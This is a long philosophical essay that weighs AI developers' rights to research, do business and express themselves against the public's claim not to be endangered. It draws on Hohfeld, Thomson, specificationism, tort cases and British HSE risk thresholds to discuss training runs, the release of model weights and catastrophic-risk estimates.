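# Developers' rights to research, enterprise and expression weighed against public safety claims

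## The rights in play and the claim not to be endangered

People who build artificial intelligence often defend their work by appealing to their rights to pursue scientific inquiry, to run a business and use their own property, and to express themselves freely. People who fear the work appeal to the right not to be endangered. These claims conflicted in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's reason was security. Such requests stem from the worry that a capable enough model could help someone cause mass harm, or cause it unaided.

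Whether OpenAI had a right to release the model on its own schedule depends on what "a right" means, and lawyers and philosophers use the word in several senses.

### What a right to build consists of

The standard analysis of rights comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke them down into four elements. The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*. A *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty. OpenAI has a liberty to train a model on its own computers if it has no duty not to. A *claim* puts a duty on somebody else. If OpenAI has paid a data center for computing time, it has a claim that the data center supply that time. A *power* is the ability to change people's liberties, claims and duties. OpenAI exercises one when it licenses a model to a customer, and Congress exercises one when it bans something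 previously lawful. An *immunity* is the absence of such a power in someone else. Under the Constitution, Congress cannot require Americans to kneel daily before a cross, so Americans have an immunity from any such law.

The administration's June message was, on its face, a request. It exercised no legal power in making it, so OpenAI kept whatever liberty it had before. An order backed by a statute would have replaced that liberty with a duty.

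A bare liberty, or privilege, is worth little because, as Thomson (1990) argues in *The Realm of Rights*, no privilege entails any claim. Thomson illustrates this with an example of Hohfeld's. The owner of a salad gives a guest permission to eat it, if the guest can, but does not promise to stay out of the way. The guest wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and the owner wrongs nobody by gripping the dish so tightly that the guest cannot get at the food.

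A developer in a country without AI laws is in the guest's position. It breaks no law by building, but nobody has to sell it chips or electricity, and the legislature can pass a law against its work at any time. Thomson finds everyone in this position in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where each person has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, so nobody can complain of anything that anyone else does. A laboratory there may build AI, but it can't complain if its neighbors shut it down.

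The developer's liberty becomes a right against regulation only if the developer also has claims against interference. Thomson reserves the phrase "being at liberty" for a person who has these claims and is under no duty. The claims rule out only some kinds of interference. Snatching a diner's salad infringes a claim, but singing so beautifully that the diner forgets the salad does not. Similarly, a rival firm that hires away a laboratory's best engineers interferes with the laboratory without infringing any claim, while a burglar who wipes its servers does infringe one.

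Even that is not enough, because a legislature can usually repeal the claims that ordinary law creates. The developer also needs an immunity, which has to come from a constitution, a human rights treaty or, if the argument is moral, some reason to think that no government has legitimate authority over this sort of act. A developer who points out that building is currently legal has established only the liberty to build.

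### Coverage, weight, holder and target

Arguments about developers' rights often conflate separate questions, including whether a right applies to an act at all and whether it defeats a restriction on that act. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, writing about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, called the first *coverage* and the second *protection*. A right covers an act if the government needs special justification to restrict it, and protects the act if the restriction fails that test. Perjury, conspiracy and commercial fraud all consist of words, yet American courts have historically treated laws against them as outside the First Amendment's coverage. The amendment does cover a newspaper's defamatory falsehood about a senator, so the senator must prove that the paper knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If the senator proves this, the paper loses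 even though its statement was covered. Similarly, a developer whose act is covered can require the government to justify a restriction, but may still lose.

How much the right weighs is a separate question. A government may need a very strong reason to censor a scientific paper but only an adequate one to require a license for a factory, even though both restrict someone's freedom.

It also matters who holds each right. A researcher's freedom to investigate does not automatically belong to the company that employs the researcher, and a user's interest in receiving information differs from the company's interest in selling it.

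Rights also differ in whom they bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* emphasizes that Hohfeld's four positions are all relations between parties, and Thomson adds that every claim must be against something in particular. The First Amendment binds the government, so a cloud company that refuses to host a model does not infringe it, however much the refusal hurts the developer. The right not to be harmed, by contrast, holds against everyone, including developers.

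The slogan "code is speech, so the government cannot stop the release" assumes a favorable answer to all of these questions. "Code is speech" addresses only whether the right covers code, not how much weight the right carries or who holds it.

### Publishing, training, selling and releasing

"Building AI" covers at least four acts that deserve separate treatment, because they involve different liberties and leave the developer with different amounts of control.

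*Publishing ideas* means describing a method, for example in a paper or a talk. Readers still need computers, data and skill to turn the description into a working model. This is the act closest to ordinary scientific expression, and any danger depends on what other people do with the description.

A training experiment need not communicate anything to anyone, so the developer relies on freedom of inquiry and the right to use its own property. But an experiment inside a company's data center can endanger outsiders, because the model's makers, or someone who steals it, can put it to dangerous use. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

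*Selling access* is a commercial transaction. The customer sends requests to a model that stays on the company's machines, so the company can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. Approving customers one by one, as the administration wanted for GPT-5.6, makes sense only because the company keeps this control.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with its architecture they make up the working model. A developer that publishes the weights loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, because anyone can copy and alter the files. CBS News reports two other problems in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Developers defend releasing weights as free expression because it resembles publication, but a release also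 gives people a working tool. If a government later discovers a danger, it can order a company to suspend paid access to a model, but it has no comparable way to recall copies of published weights.

A good argument for letting developers do one thing may not justify letting them do another. Freedom to publish a training method does not include freedom to run the training, and a strong argument against releasing a model's weights may be a weak one against selling supervised access to the model.

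### From harm to risk

The public's side of the dispute is less contested, since hardly anyone denies a right not to be harmed, at least if harm means something like death or injury. Thomson's Harm Thesis is that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm, and she applies it even to harm that nobody could have foreseen. In one of her cases, a man comes home and flips the light switch, as he does every evening. Through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this sends a small flash of lightning through the house next door. If the flash injures the neighbor, the man has infringed the neighbor's claim, though he is not at fault. (Infringing a right means acting against it, perhaps justifiably, while violating it means doing so without justification.) On this view, a developer whose model kills people has infringed their claims, however careful the developer was.

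That verdict comes only after the deaths. Someone who objects beforehand to a training run or a release needs a further right, a claim against being put at risk, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has one. Since a liberty is just the absence of a duty, if the public has such a claim, the developer has no liberty with respect to the public to endanger it, even if no statute forbids the conduct. Thomson points out that liberties are relative to particular people, since I may owe you no duty to keep off a third person's roses and still owe that duty to the roses' owner.

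The case for the further right usually begins with Russian roulette. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) describes a version in which the victim is asleep and the chamber turns out to be empty, so the victim suffers neither injury nor fear. Philosophers call this "pure" risk imposition, and Thomson examined it in her 1986 essay "Imposing Risks". Yet no amount of pleasure could justify pulling the trigger, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. These are the usual signs that a right has been infringed, and the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself.

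McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that we have the right that others not impose risks of harm on us. McCarthy argues that this right explains things we already believe. It explains why a scientist may expose a person to radiation only with that person's consent. It also explains why we may use force against some risky behavior but not against, for example, rudeness, which is wrong but infringes nobody's rights. And it fits the belief that people who impose risks can owe compensation.

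Thomson, whose examples set up much of this debate, does not accept the Risk Thesis. She imagines a landowner who throws a log into the highway. A man who walks to work that way every morning might trip over it. So might someone who is in Hong Kong that day, if he changed his plans and flew in. She asks whether the landowner infringed his claim too, along with the claim of every person in the universe who could have got there. Limiting the claim to high risks does not obviously help, because the log might have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, and Thomson doubts that the risk has a single size. She thinks we can explain why Russian roulette is wrong without appealing to such a claim. The shooter puts the victim at a serious disadvantage, and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible.

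McCarthy has an answer on both counts. To measure the burden of a risk, multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

burden = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

If we multiply the probability of a harm by its size, a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm, or as one unit for certain. The total includes the bruise, the arm and the neck. Rights are also not absolute, and this applies to the rights of the man in Hong Kong. A person who will die without a drug may take a little from an absent owner's ample supply. This infringes the owner's right permissibly, but the person must compensate the owner. The smaller the burden an infringement imposes, the less good it takes to justify it, so very little good is needed to justify the tiny risks of a country drive.

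This works less well when the risk is tiny. Smith gives the example of making toast, which has roughly a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. Under the Risk Thesis, making toast infringes the neighbor's rights, and a small pleasure justifies the infringement, even though pleasure was not supposed to be able to justify one. Critics call this the cheapening of rights, and it is a real weakness of the view. It matters less for the AI dispute, unless the chance of catastrophe is also tiny.

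A right against only high risks would avoid the toast problem, but McCarthy has a counterexample that suits AI rather well. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. If the threshold for "high" falls between those two risks, he infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river, even though the expected number of deaths is 1 for the river and 1 in 100,000 for the pond. If the risks to the million people are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is about 63 percent.

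An AI catastrophe would also spread its risk thinly, but the deaths would happen all at once. Suppose a single event will kill either all million people or none of them. Each person's risk is still one in a million and the expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that anybody dies drops to one in a million. Adding up the individual burdens gives the same total in both cases, so anyone who thinks losing everyone at once is worse than scattered deaths with the same expected total needs an argument beyond the individual right.

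### What a harmless risk takes away

The main doubt about a right not to be endangered is whether people lose anything when they are put at risk but not hurt. On the interest theory, one of the two leading theories of rights, the function of a right is to further its holder's interests, and a risk that comes to nothing seems to leave those interests unaffected. People do want not to be at risk, but presumably because they want not to be hurt.

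Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, holds that the risks people impose on others call for moral assessment in their own right, and that those put at risk lose some autonomy. Imposing a risk is like laying a trap. Even if nobody steps in it, the trap removes the option of walking safely across that ground, so people have fewer acceptable options whether or not they know it.

Reviewers have found this argument ingenious but not quite convincing. Kenneth Simons, in Jotwell, describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes no particular choice less safe, yet the surgeon has plainly imposed a grave risk. Simons also compares a gun fired at someone in a chair, which kills only if the person sits still, with a contraption that kills at the slightest movement. The contraption closes off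 far more options, but the gun is surely worse if the person was going to sit still anyway. An earlier Jotwell review of Oberdiek's work objects that once a gun clicks on an empty chamber, the victim's options are back where they were.

These objections damage the autonomy account more than the right it was meant to support. People can infringe rights without doing harm. Thomson notes that a trespass can take place without the victim ever learning of it, and few would deny that a stranger who naps in an empty house infringes the owner's rights, even if the owner loses nothing. The will theory, the rival to the interest theory, explains this by holding that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. The shooter's sleeping target had the authority to refuse the gamble, and the shooter overrode that authority before anyone knew where the cylinder would stop. This seems a better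 basis for a right against risk than a search for some hidden injury, although it leaves open how much risk people may refuse.

For ordinary dangers, the difference between a right not to be harmed and a right not to be endangered may matter little in practice, because courts can wait until someone is injured and then make the responsible party pay. That remedy fails when an activity might kill very many people, since the dead cannot be compensated and no company has enough assets to cover the survivors' losses. If the public had only a right not to be harmed, it could enforce that right only after the deaths, when enforcement would no longer serve its purpose.

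Developers would also gain little if Thomson is right that there is no claim against risk. She argues that throwing the log is wrong largely because the law forbids dumping debris in the highway, and that law has a good basis because the danger to everyone rises dramatically if people are generally allowed to do it. A government could restrict dangerous training or the release of weights on the same ground, without first showing that each citizen holds a claim against the developer. The developer would still need an immunity to resist the restriction.

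## What happens to a right when it conflicts with another

Suppose a developer has a right to carry out a training run, and the people nearby have a right that the developer not endanger them. If the run is dangerous, one of these rights has to give way. Some philosophers think the right that gives way still exists, and that whoever acts against it owes its holder something. Others think the right never covered this case. The disagreement affects whether a government that justifiably bans the run owes the developer anything, and what a developer who justifiably goes ahead owes the people put at risk.

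### The hiker in the cabin

The standard example comes from Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A hiker caught in a blizzard in the high mountains smashes a window of someone else's locked cabin and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay for the damage.

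Shafer-Landau (1995), in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, turns the story into a puzzle. Each of these claims looks true, but they cannot all be true together:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without the owner's permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without that permission.
4. But the hiker may use it without permission.

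Hardly anyone resolves the puzzle by saying the hiker must freeze outside. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought of rights as near-absolute limits on action, left open whether they might yield to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Infringement theorists say that the owner keeps the right but that some unauthorized uses are still permissible. Specificationists hold that acting against a real right is always impermissible, and conclude that the owner's right was never exclusive.

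A compromise view is that the owner has only a "prima facie" right, a strong consideration that becomes a full right when nothing outweighs it. Thomson thinks this is little more than a change of label, and invites readers who prefer it to pencil "pf" in front of "rights" throughout her book.

### What an overridden right leaves behind

Thomson uses a case much like Feinberg's in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). A child will die without a drug, and the only dose within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of someone who is out of town. Thomson thinks we may break open the box. Doing so infringes the owner's property rights but does not violate them, because the child's need overrides them.

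How much it takes to override a right depends on its *stringency*. The right not to be killed is far more stringent than a right over a box, so we could not kill the owner to get the drug. Thomson thinks stringency also depends on how much the holder cares. We may snap an ordinary toothpick to save a life even if its owner refuses. But if the owner of the box and the drug valued them immensely, and for no disreputable reason, Thomson thinks we would have to leave them alone, though she has some sympathy for the opposite view.

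Overriding a right requires more than showing that there would be fewer infringements overall. If a villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles, killing Charles would mean one infringement of the right to life instead of five, but you still may not do it.

After breaking open the box, we must at least offer to pay for it. Thomson takes this as evidence that the owner's right was there all along, since otherwise it is hard to see why we would have to pay. Feinberg argues the same way about the cabin. The hiker owes the owner compensation for the same reason a borrower must return what he borrowed, whereas the owner would not be entitled to sympathy or charity in the same way. Philosophers call what remains after a justified infringement the *moral residue*.

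A right that gives way can create duties before the act as well as after it. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson imagines a manufacturer who contracts to deliver 100 widgets to each of two companies on Friday, then learns that it can make only 100 because of a supplier's failure. One company will lose $1,000 without its widgets and the other will lose $800. The manufacturer has to warn both companies and try to buy a release from one of them, and if there is no time for that, it should absorb at least part of the loss later. It may not just fill the more important order and forget the other. These duties would be strange if the company that goes without never had a claim to the widgets. Thomson concludes that a claim constrains other people in several ways. Normally they must do what it requires, and when they justifiably don't, they may have to seek a release beforehand or pay compensation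 afterward.

Bernard Williams and others would add guilt to the residue. Thomson doubts this, because she thinks someone who causes a loss through no fault of his own, and cannot make it good, may deeply regret it but would be irrational to feel guilty.

Infringement theorists disagree about how much to pay the person whose right was infringed. Feinberg calls the payment compensation, while Thomson's 1977 essay treats it as a way of sharing a burden fairly. She argues that since everyone is responsible for saving the child, the owner of the drug should bear the same share of the cost as each rescuer. Her later book adds that it matters whose need was being met. A father may drive across a neighbor's crops to get his sick child to the hospital, but he should not leave the neighbor to pay for the damage. If he is rescuing a stranger's child, perhaps the neighbor should contribute. Developers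 often describe their work as serving humanity, which would make them like the man rescuing a stranger's child, but they also expect to earn money from it.

### Rights with the exceptions built in

For a specificationist, "the owner has an exclusive right to the cabin" is short for something like "the owner has a right that others not use the cabin without permission, except to save a life," with further exceptions added. The hiker therefore does nothing contrary to the owner's right.

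Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, distinguishes two versions of the idea. In Shafer-Landau's version, the exception is part of the right's content, so the owner always has the same limited right. In the philosopher Kit Wellman's, the claim exists only under certain conditions, so the hiker's danger removes the owner's claim against the hiker. The hiker may enter without infringing any right in both versions.

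The main argument for specificationism rests on what "duty" means. According to Shafer-Landau, having a full duty not to do something means being forbidden to do it, and a right that imposed no such duty on others would protect nobody. So if the hiker may go in, the owner has no right that the hiker stay out. Thomson thinks this picture of morality is too simple, because it assumes that a promise or a claim can matter only by settling what somebody ought to do. She cites the disappointed widget company as evidence that claims can matter in other ways.

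Feinberg points out that if rights are absolute, they can't conflict, any more than an irresistible force can meet an immovable object. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that a set of rights is acceptable only if people can exercise all of them jointly. *Copyright and Freedom of Expression* notes that he does not recognize even the possibility of a conflict. He models rights on property. If each right is a title to particular things at particular times, and no two titles overlap, nobody's exercise of a right can interfere with anyone else's.

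Requiring rights to be jointly exercisable works well for a tennis court with a booking sheet. It helps less with danger, because a laboratory can use only its own computers and still put the whole neighborhood at risk. The rights would fit together if the laboratory could run whatever it liked and the neighbors had no right against the danger, but they would fit together equally well if the neighbors could veto every risky run. Joint exercisability rules out giving both sides everything they ask for, but it doesn't determine how much risk the laboratory may impose.

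An infringement theorist can accept that some rights don't cover every situation and still insist that the cabin owner's right applied. Feinberg, who introduced the cabin example, thinks that a person who kills an attacker in self-defense owes the attacker's heirs nothing, and he suggests that the attacker's right to life may not extend that far. He contrasts this with Thomson's example of an attacker who drives a tank with an innocent child tied to the front. If the intended victim survives by blowing up the tank, he acts permissibly but infringes the child's right, and he must try to make amends to the parents.

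### The ship at the dock

The Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a case similar to the cabin case in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). On the night of November 27, 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth in a 50-mile-an-hour wind that was still rising. The ship signaled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the lines as they wore through, and the storm repeatedly threw the hull against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court reasoned that a starving man may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can.

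The court did not think people must pay for every loss they cause. If the lines had parted without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. Two dissenting judges thought the owner owed nothing even on the actual facts, because somebody who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it takes the risk that a storm will catch one there.

Thomson reads the case as an infringement of the dock owner's right. On this reading, the dock owner had a legal claim that the ship cast off, and although the captain was right to stay, payment was due because that claim was real. A specificationist, who denies that the dock owner's right extended to a ship in a storm, must explain the payment another way. Shafer-Landau suggests that the dock owner may have had a right that nobody use the dock in an emergency without paying for the damage. Similarly, a driver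 who fills up at a gas station infringes no right by taking the gas, but would infringe one by leaving without paying.

Thomson distrusts rights of the form "do this or pay". Someone who breaks a promise for no good reason and mails a check has not done what the promise required, and a captain can't occupy another person's dock on a calm day just because he is willing to pay. A specificationist can add conditions to the dock owner's right, so that the captain must leave in calm weather, may stay in a storm, and must pay if he stays. But the right gets longer with every case, and simplicity was supposed to be one of the view's attractions.

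The opinion also discusses *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case about a boat that tied up at a private dock in a storm without permission. The Vermont court held that this was not a trespass, and it held the dock's owner liable because his employee had cast the boat off. The Minnesota judges believed that if the boat had stayed and damaged the dock, the boat's owner would have had to pay. Specificationism fits rather well with the view that the boat's owner did not trespass but would have owed money for any damage. Thomson can accommodate the dock owner's liability, since she denies that people may always enforce their claims. She says it would be appalling for a landowner to threaten to shoot a parent who is crossing his land to reach a hospital, even though the landowner has a claim that people stay off. The two cases show that people can owe money for damage they were right to cause, but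 they don't settle whether causing it infringed a right.

### Explaining too little and constraining too little

Thomson mainly objects that specified rights reverse the order of explanation. To find out whether the owner's right has an exception for blizzards, we apparently must first decide whether the hiker may go in. But then we cannot explain why the hiker may go in by citing the limits of the owner's right.

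Shafer-Landau replies that the exceptions might be few and general, such as "unless this is necessary to save a life". We could know these in advance and apply them to new facts, as we do with any moral principle. A surprising case might force us to revise the list, but infringement theorists face the same difficulty, because deciding when another consideration overrides a right takes the same weighing as deciding where the right ends.

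This seems correct, but it makes rights less useful in an argument. If a laboratory claims a right to train a model, a specificationist has to ask whether that right contains an exception for training runs this dangerous, which was already the question in dispute. Feinberg adds that a full statement of even the right to life would fill a book and divide its supporters into "a hundred quarreling sects". Shafer-Landau answers that we can know most of what a right contains without knowing all of it. That is true, but one would expect the unknown part to concern new technologies.

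The opposite complaint is that a right is too weak to constrain anyone if others may justifiably infringe it. Shafer-Landau points out that if rights can be overridden, we can't tell from a right alone what anyone may do. Oberdiek's *Lost in Moral Space* (2004) tries to rebut Thomson's arguments for separating infringement from violation. Botterell's *In Defence of Infringement* (2008) replies that the rebuttals fail and that rights can be permissibly infringed, but Oberdiek was not persuaded. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* sides with Thomson against Shafer-Landau.

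Thomson herself holds that rights have great but not infinite weight. A right is a strong reason to do what it requires, and very often a decisive one. The case of Charles supports her, since his right holds even against the prospect of five other killings. On this view, a right can be a serious constraint, but anyone who invokes one has to say how stringent it is.

The two sides also dispute whether compensation is good evidence of infringement. Shafer-Landau imagines running across a lawn to save a child from drowning next door. If this infringes the lawn owner's right, the infringement calls for no compensation, so infringement alone can't explain why people have to pay. Thomson has a fairly easy reply, because she holds that nobody owes compensation where there is no loss. Shafer-Landau's gas station example is meant to show that people can have to pay even when they have infringed nothing.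 But the driver in that example accepts an offer to sell, unlike the hiker, who made no deal with anyone.

Spafford gives a different argument against the link. Suppose an unforeseeable computer glitch sends you an email that appears to be from a friend, giving you permission to do something. You do it, and the friend suffers a considerable loss. Because the friend never consented, you have infringed the friend's claim, but you are blameless. Spafford thinks it would be unfair for you to bear the whole loss. On the luck egalitarian view that nobody should end up worse off than others through bad luck, the fair arrangement is to divide the loss equally, and what you in particular owe is an apology. Spafford also thinks specificationists can't avoid the problem by adding an exception for misleading emails, because the exception would make your act permissible, and Spafford thinks it was wrong,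 though excusable.

### A training run that the government stops

Suppose a laboratory has spent $200 million preparing a training run. By the best estimate, the resulting model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, so the expected number of deaths is 100. Suppose also that the government forbids the run and is right to do so.

On the infringement account, the government owes the laboratory compensation for stopping the run only if the laboratory had a claim against being stopped. Thomson thinks that people who are about to infringe the claims of others forfeit some of their own claims to noninterference. If the run would infringe a million people's claims not to be put at risk, the laboratory is more like Feinberg's attacker than the owner of the cabin, and an infringement theorist can agree with a specificationist that the government owes it nothing.

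If there is no claim against mere risk, as Thomson believes, the laboratory has a better case. It looks more like the owner of the drug, who is asked to give something up because others need it. The government should then have tried to negotiate, and if the laboratory should bear only the same share of the cost as everyone else, the public would have to cover nearly all of the $200 million. So the public could owe the laboratory almost nothing or almost the full amount, depending on whether there is a claim against mere risk, which the choice between the two accounts does not settle.

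Even then, the comparison with the drug favours the laboratory, because the drug's owner did not make the child ill, while the laboratory's own project creates the danger. The Supreme Court of Minnesota drew a similar distinction in *Vincent*. It stressed that nothing belonging to the dock owner had threatened life or property, so this was not a case of destroying a dangerous thing to prevent a disaster. A laboratory that demands payment for not endangering people is in the position of the dangerous thing's owner.

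Existing law does not follow either theory consistently. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* observes that a speaker whom the government silences because of a clear and present danger has still lost the ability to exercise a constitutional right, and asks whether such people should get redress. In the United States they ordinarily get none, though the government must pay for land it takes for public use. Separate property rules apply when the government closes a business.

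The accounts differ more clearly if the regulators turn out to be mistaken. Suppose stopping the run was reasonable on the evidence, but later research shows that the run would have been harmless. An infringement theorist can say that the laboratory kept its claim throughout, so the government owes it something. On Spafford's view, the government would owe an apology, and everyone would share the loss. A specificationist who wants to say that the regulators infringed nothing needs an exception that depends on the evidence of danger, whether or not the danger is real. The laboratory's right would then cover less whenever a reasonable official was misinformed, which is a strange property for a right.

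### A training run that goes ahead

Suppose the benefits of the run are large enough to justify going ahead, and no disaster follows. On both accounts, the laboratory acted permissibly. On McCarthy's view, it has still infringed a million claims and may have to pay compensation for each. If people want $1,000 each to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the laboratory could owe $1 billion even though nobody was harmed. Thomson doubts that risk alone infringes any claim, so on her view the laboratory may owe nothing.

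A specificationist can reach either result. If people's right not to be endangered has an exception for runs this beneficial, the laboratory has infringed no right. If they have a right not to be endangered without payment, the laboratory owes the same $1 billion. Shafer-Landau accepts that specificationism does not determine which exceptions a right contains, and that duties to pay can come from considerations other than rights. A specificationist who includes the payment in the right and an infringement theorist who counts it as residue differ only in wording.

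If the disaster happens, the laboratory is in roughly the position of the *Reynolds*, because it deliberately pursued its own project and other people were harmed as a result. *Responsibility and compensation rights* asks whether people who never pose a risk of harm to others have a right to full compensation when someone intrudes on their rights and harms them, or whether the intruder's responsibility for the harm limits what the victims can claim. That responsibility depends partly on what the intruder could foresee, and a laboratory that had read the estimate beforehand could not claim that the disaster was a surprise.

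But the *Reynolds* did $500 of damage, and its owner could pay. Thomson considers the possibility that the owner of the drug has two rights, a simple one that we not take it without consent and a more complex one that we not take it without consent *and* without reimbursement. The child's need overrides the simple right, but the complex one is more stringent, and if we know we'll never be able to pay, we may have to leave the drug. Thomson doesn't rely on this idea, and prefers to say that the simple right becomes more stringent when the owner cares more about the drug. For the training run, the two-rights idea would mean that a laboratory can't justify a risk by promising compensation it could never deliver. A specificationist could reach the same conclusion by denying that the right not to be endangered has any exception for harms that nobody could compensate for.

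The accounts differ most in what they imply the laboratory should do before the run begins. If the people at risk have a claim that the laboratory is about to infringe, it should ask them to release it from that claim where it can, as the widget manufacturer had to. It cannot negotiate with a million people one by one, but it can disclose the estimate and put the decision to a government that represents them. If their right contains an exception for this run, they have no claim to release, and a specificationist who thinks the laboratory should ask anyway needs a different reason.

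## When a liberty includes permission to put others at risk

People constantly endanger one another. Any driver might hit a pedestrian, any airliner might crash into a house, and any doctor who prescribes penicillin might kill a patient with an undiagnosed allergy. An absolute right against risk would forbid all of this and nearly everything else, which philosophers call the *problem of paralysis*. A plausible right against risk must therefore leave people some liberty to endanger others, and a developer can ask whether that liberty extends to AI.

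Most proposed limits on the right allow ordinary driving. They allow it for different reasons, though, and the reasons matter once the danger is much larger than a car. As a test case, take a developer whose next system has a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. (Counting future generations would raise the stakes, but whether people who may never exist have claims is a separate dispute.)

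Many people in the field think the danger from AI is greater than 1%. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization at 10% to 25%. These estimates cover AI as a whole, so one company's system could carry much less risk, and a catastrophe might not kill everyone.

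### A number that is low enough

The simplest way to limit the right is to pick a probability below which a risk doesn't count. Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published several such numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the HSE regards the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It tolerates intermediate risks if the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable, and it seldom asks for further action on the lowest risks.

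Britain's Health and Safety Executive bases its upper limit for risk on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. For members of the public, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the agency treats a chance below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Actual risks are usually far below the limit. In the late 1990s, for example, the annual risk of death from domestic gas and similar uses in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million.

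The test case exceeds the annual limit a hundredfold. Somebody would have to live at the limit for about a century to accumulate a 1% chance of death. The HSE also proposes to call the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If the tolerable frequency were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion per year. This extrapolation is crude. The HSE based its criterion on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam. But the HSE also thinks society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

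The HSE calls its figures guidelines, and people still argue about how to apply them. In March 2026, the UK government responded to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) by promising an expert panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. The panel is part of a plan to speed up nuclear projects.

Any such number needs a reason for drawing the line there, and Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, could not find a principled one. In his natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If even the smallest certain harm counts, it is hard to see why a small expected harm would not. Nozick adds that whether a risk is allowed can't depend on probability alone, because a train may endanger a passerby as much as Russian roulette with enough chambers does, and we allow trains because they are more valuable.

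This objection weakens the exact numbers more than the verdict on the test case. Firing a hundred-chamber revolver with one bullet at someone carries a 1% risk of shooting them, which is still unacceptable. A developer who relies on a threshold has to argue that the true risk is far lower, which raises the problem of how anyone could know. A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people share it, as with McCarthy's chemical in the river. A 1 in 2 million chance of killing everybody would be broadly acceptable by the HSE's standard for individuals, even though the expected number of deaths is 4,000.

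### Danger in both directions

Perhaps driving is acceptable because drivers endanger each other about equally. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) bases an account of accident law on this idea. Fletcher holds that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, so people must accept the risks they all impose on one another. He calls a risk *nonreciprocal* if it is greater than the risks its victim imposes in return and different in kind, and he holds that anyone injured by such a risk is entitled to compensation.

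Two planes in the same airspace put each other at risk of a collision. A homeowner poses no danger to the plane overhead, so a pilot who crashes into the house has to pay for the damage even after flying carefully. Similarly, a pet dog adds to a level of danger that the neighbors' own pets and children also create, while a wild animal exceeds that level.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on the surroundings. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the case would have come out differently in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common. Rival AI laboratories may likewise impose reciprocal risks. But hardly any of the 8 billion people in the test case own a laboratory, and the rest do nothing that exposes the developer to a comparable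 danger.

The 1% risk is therefore about as nonreciprocal as a risk can be. But Fletcher says that a breach of equal security does not by itself entitle the victims to an injunction, because society may need to distribute risks unequally. They get compensation in place of their security. People who are killed can't collect compensation, so someone who accepts Fletcher's principle needs another remedy for this case, and the obvious one is to stop the developer beforehand.

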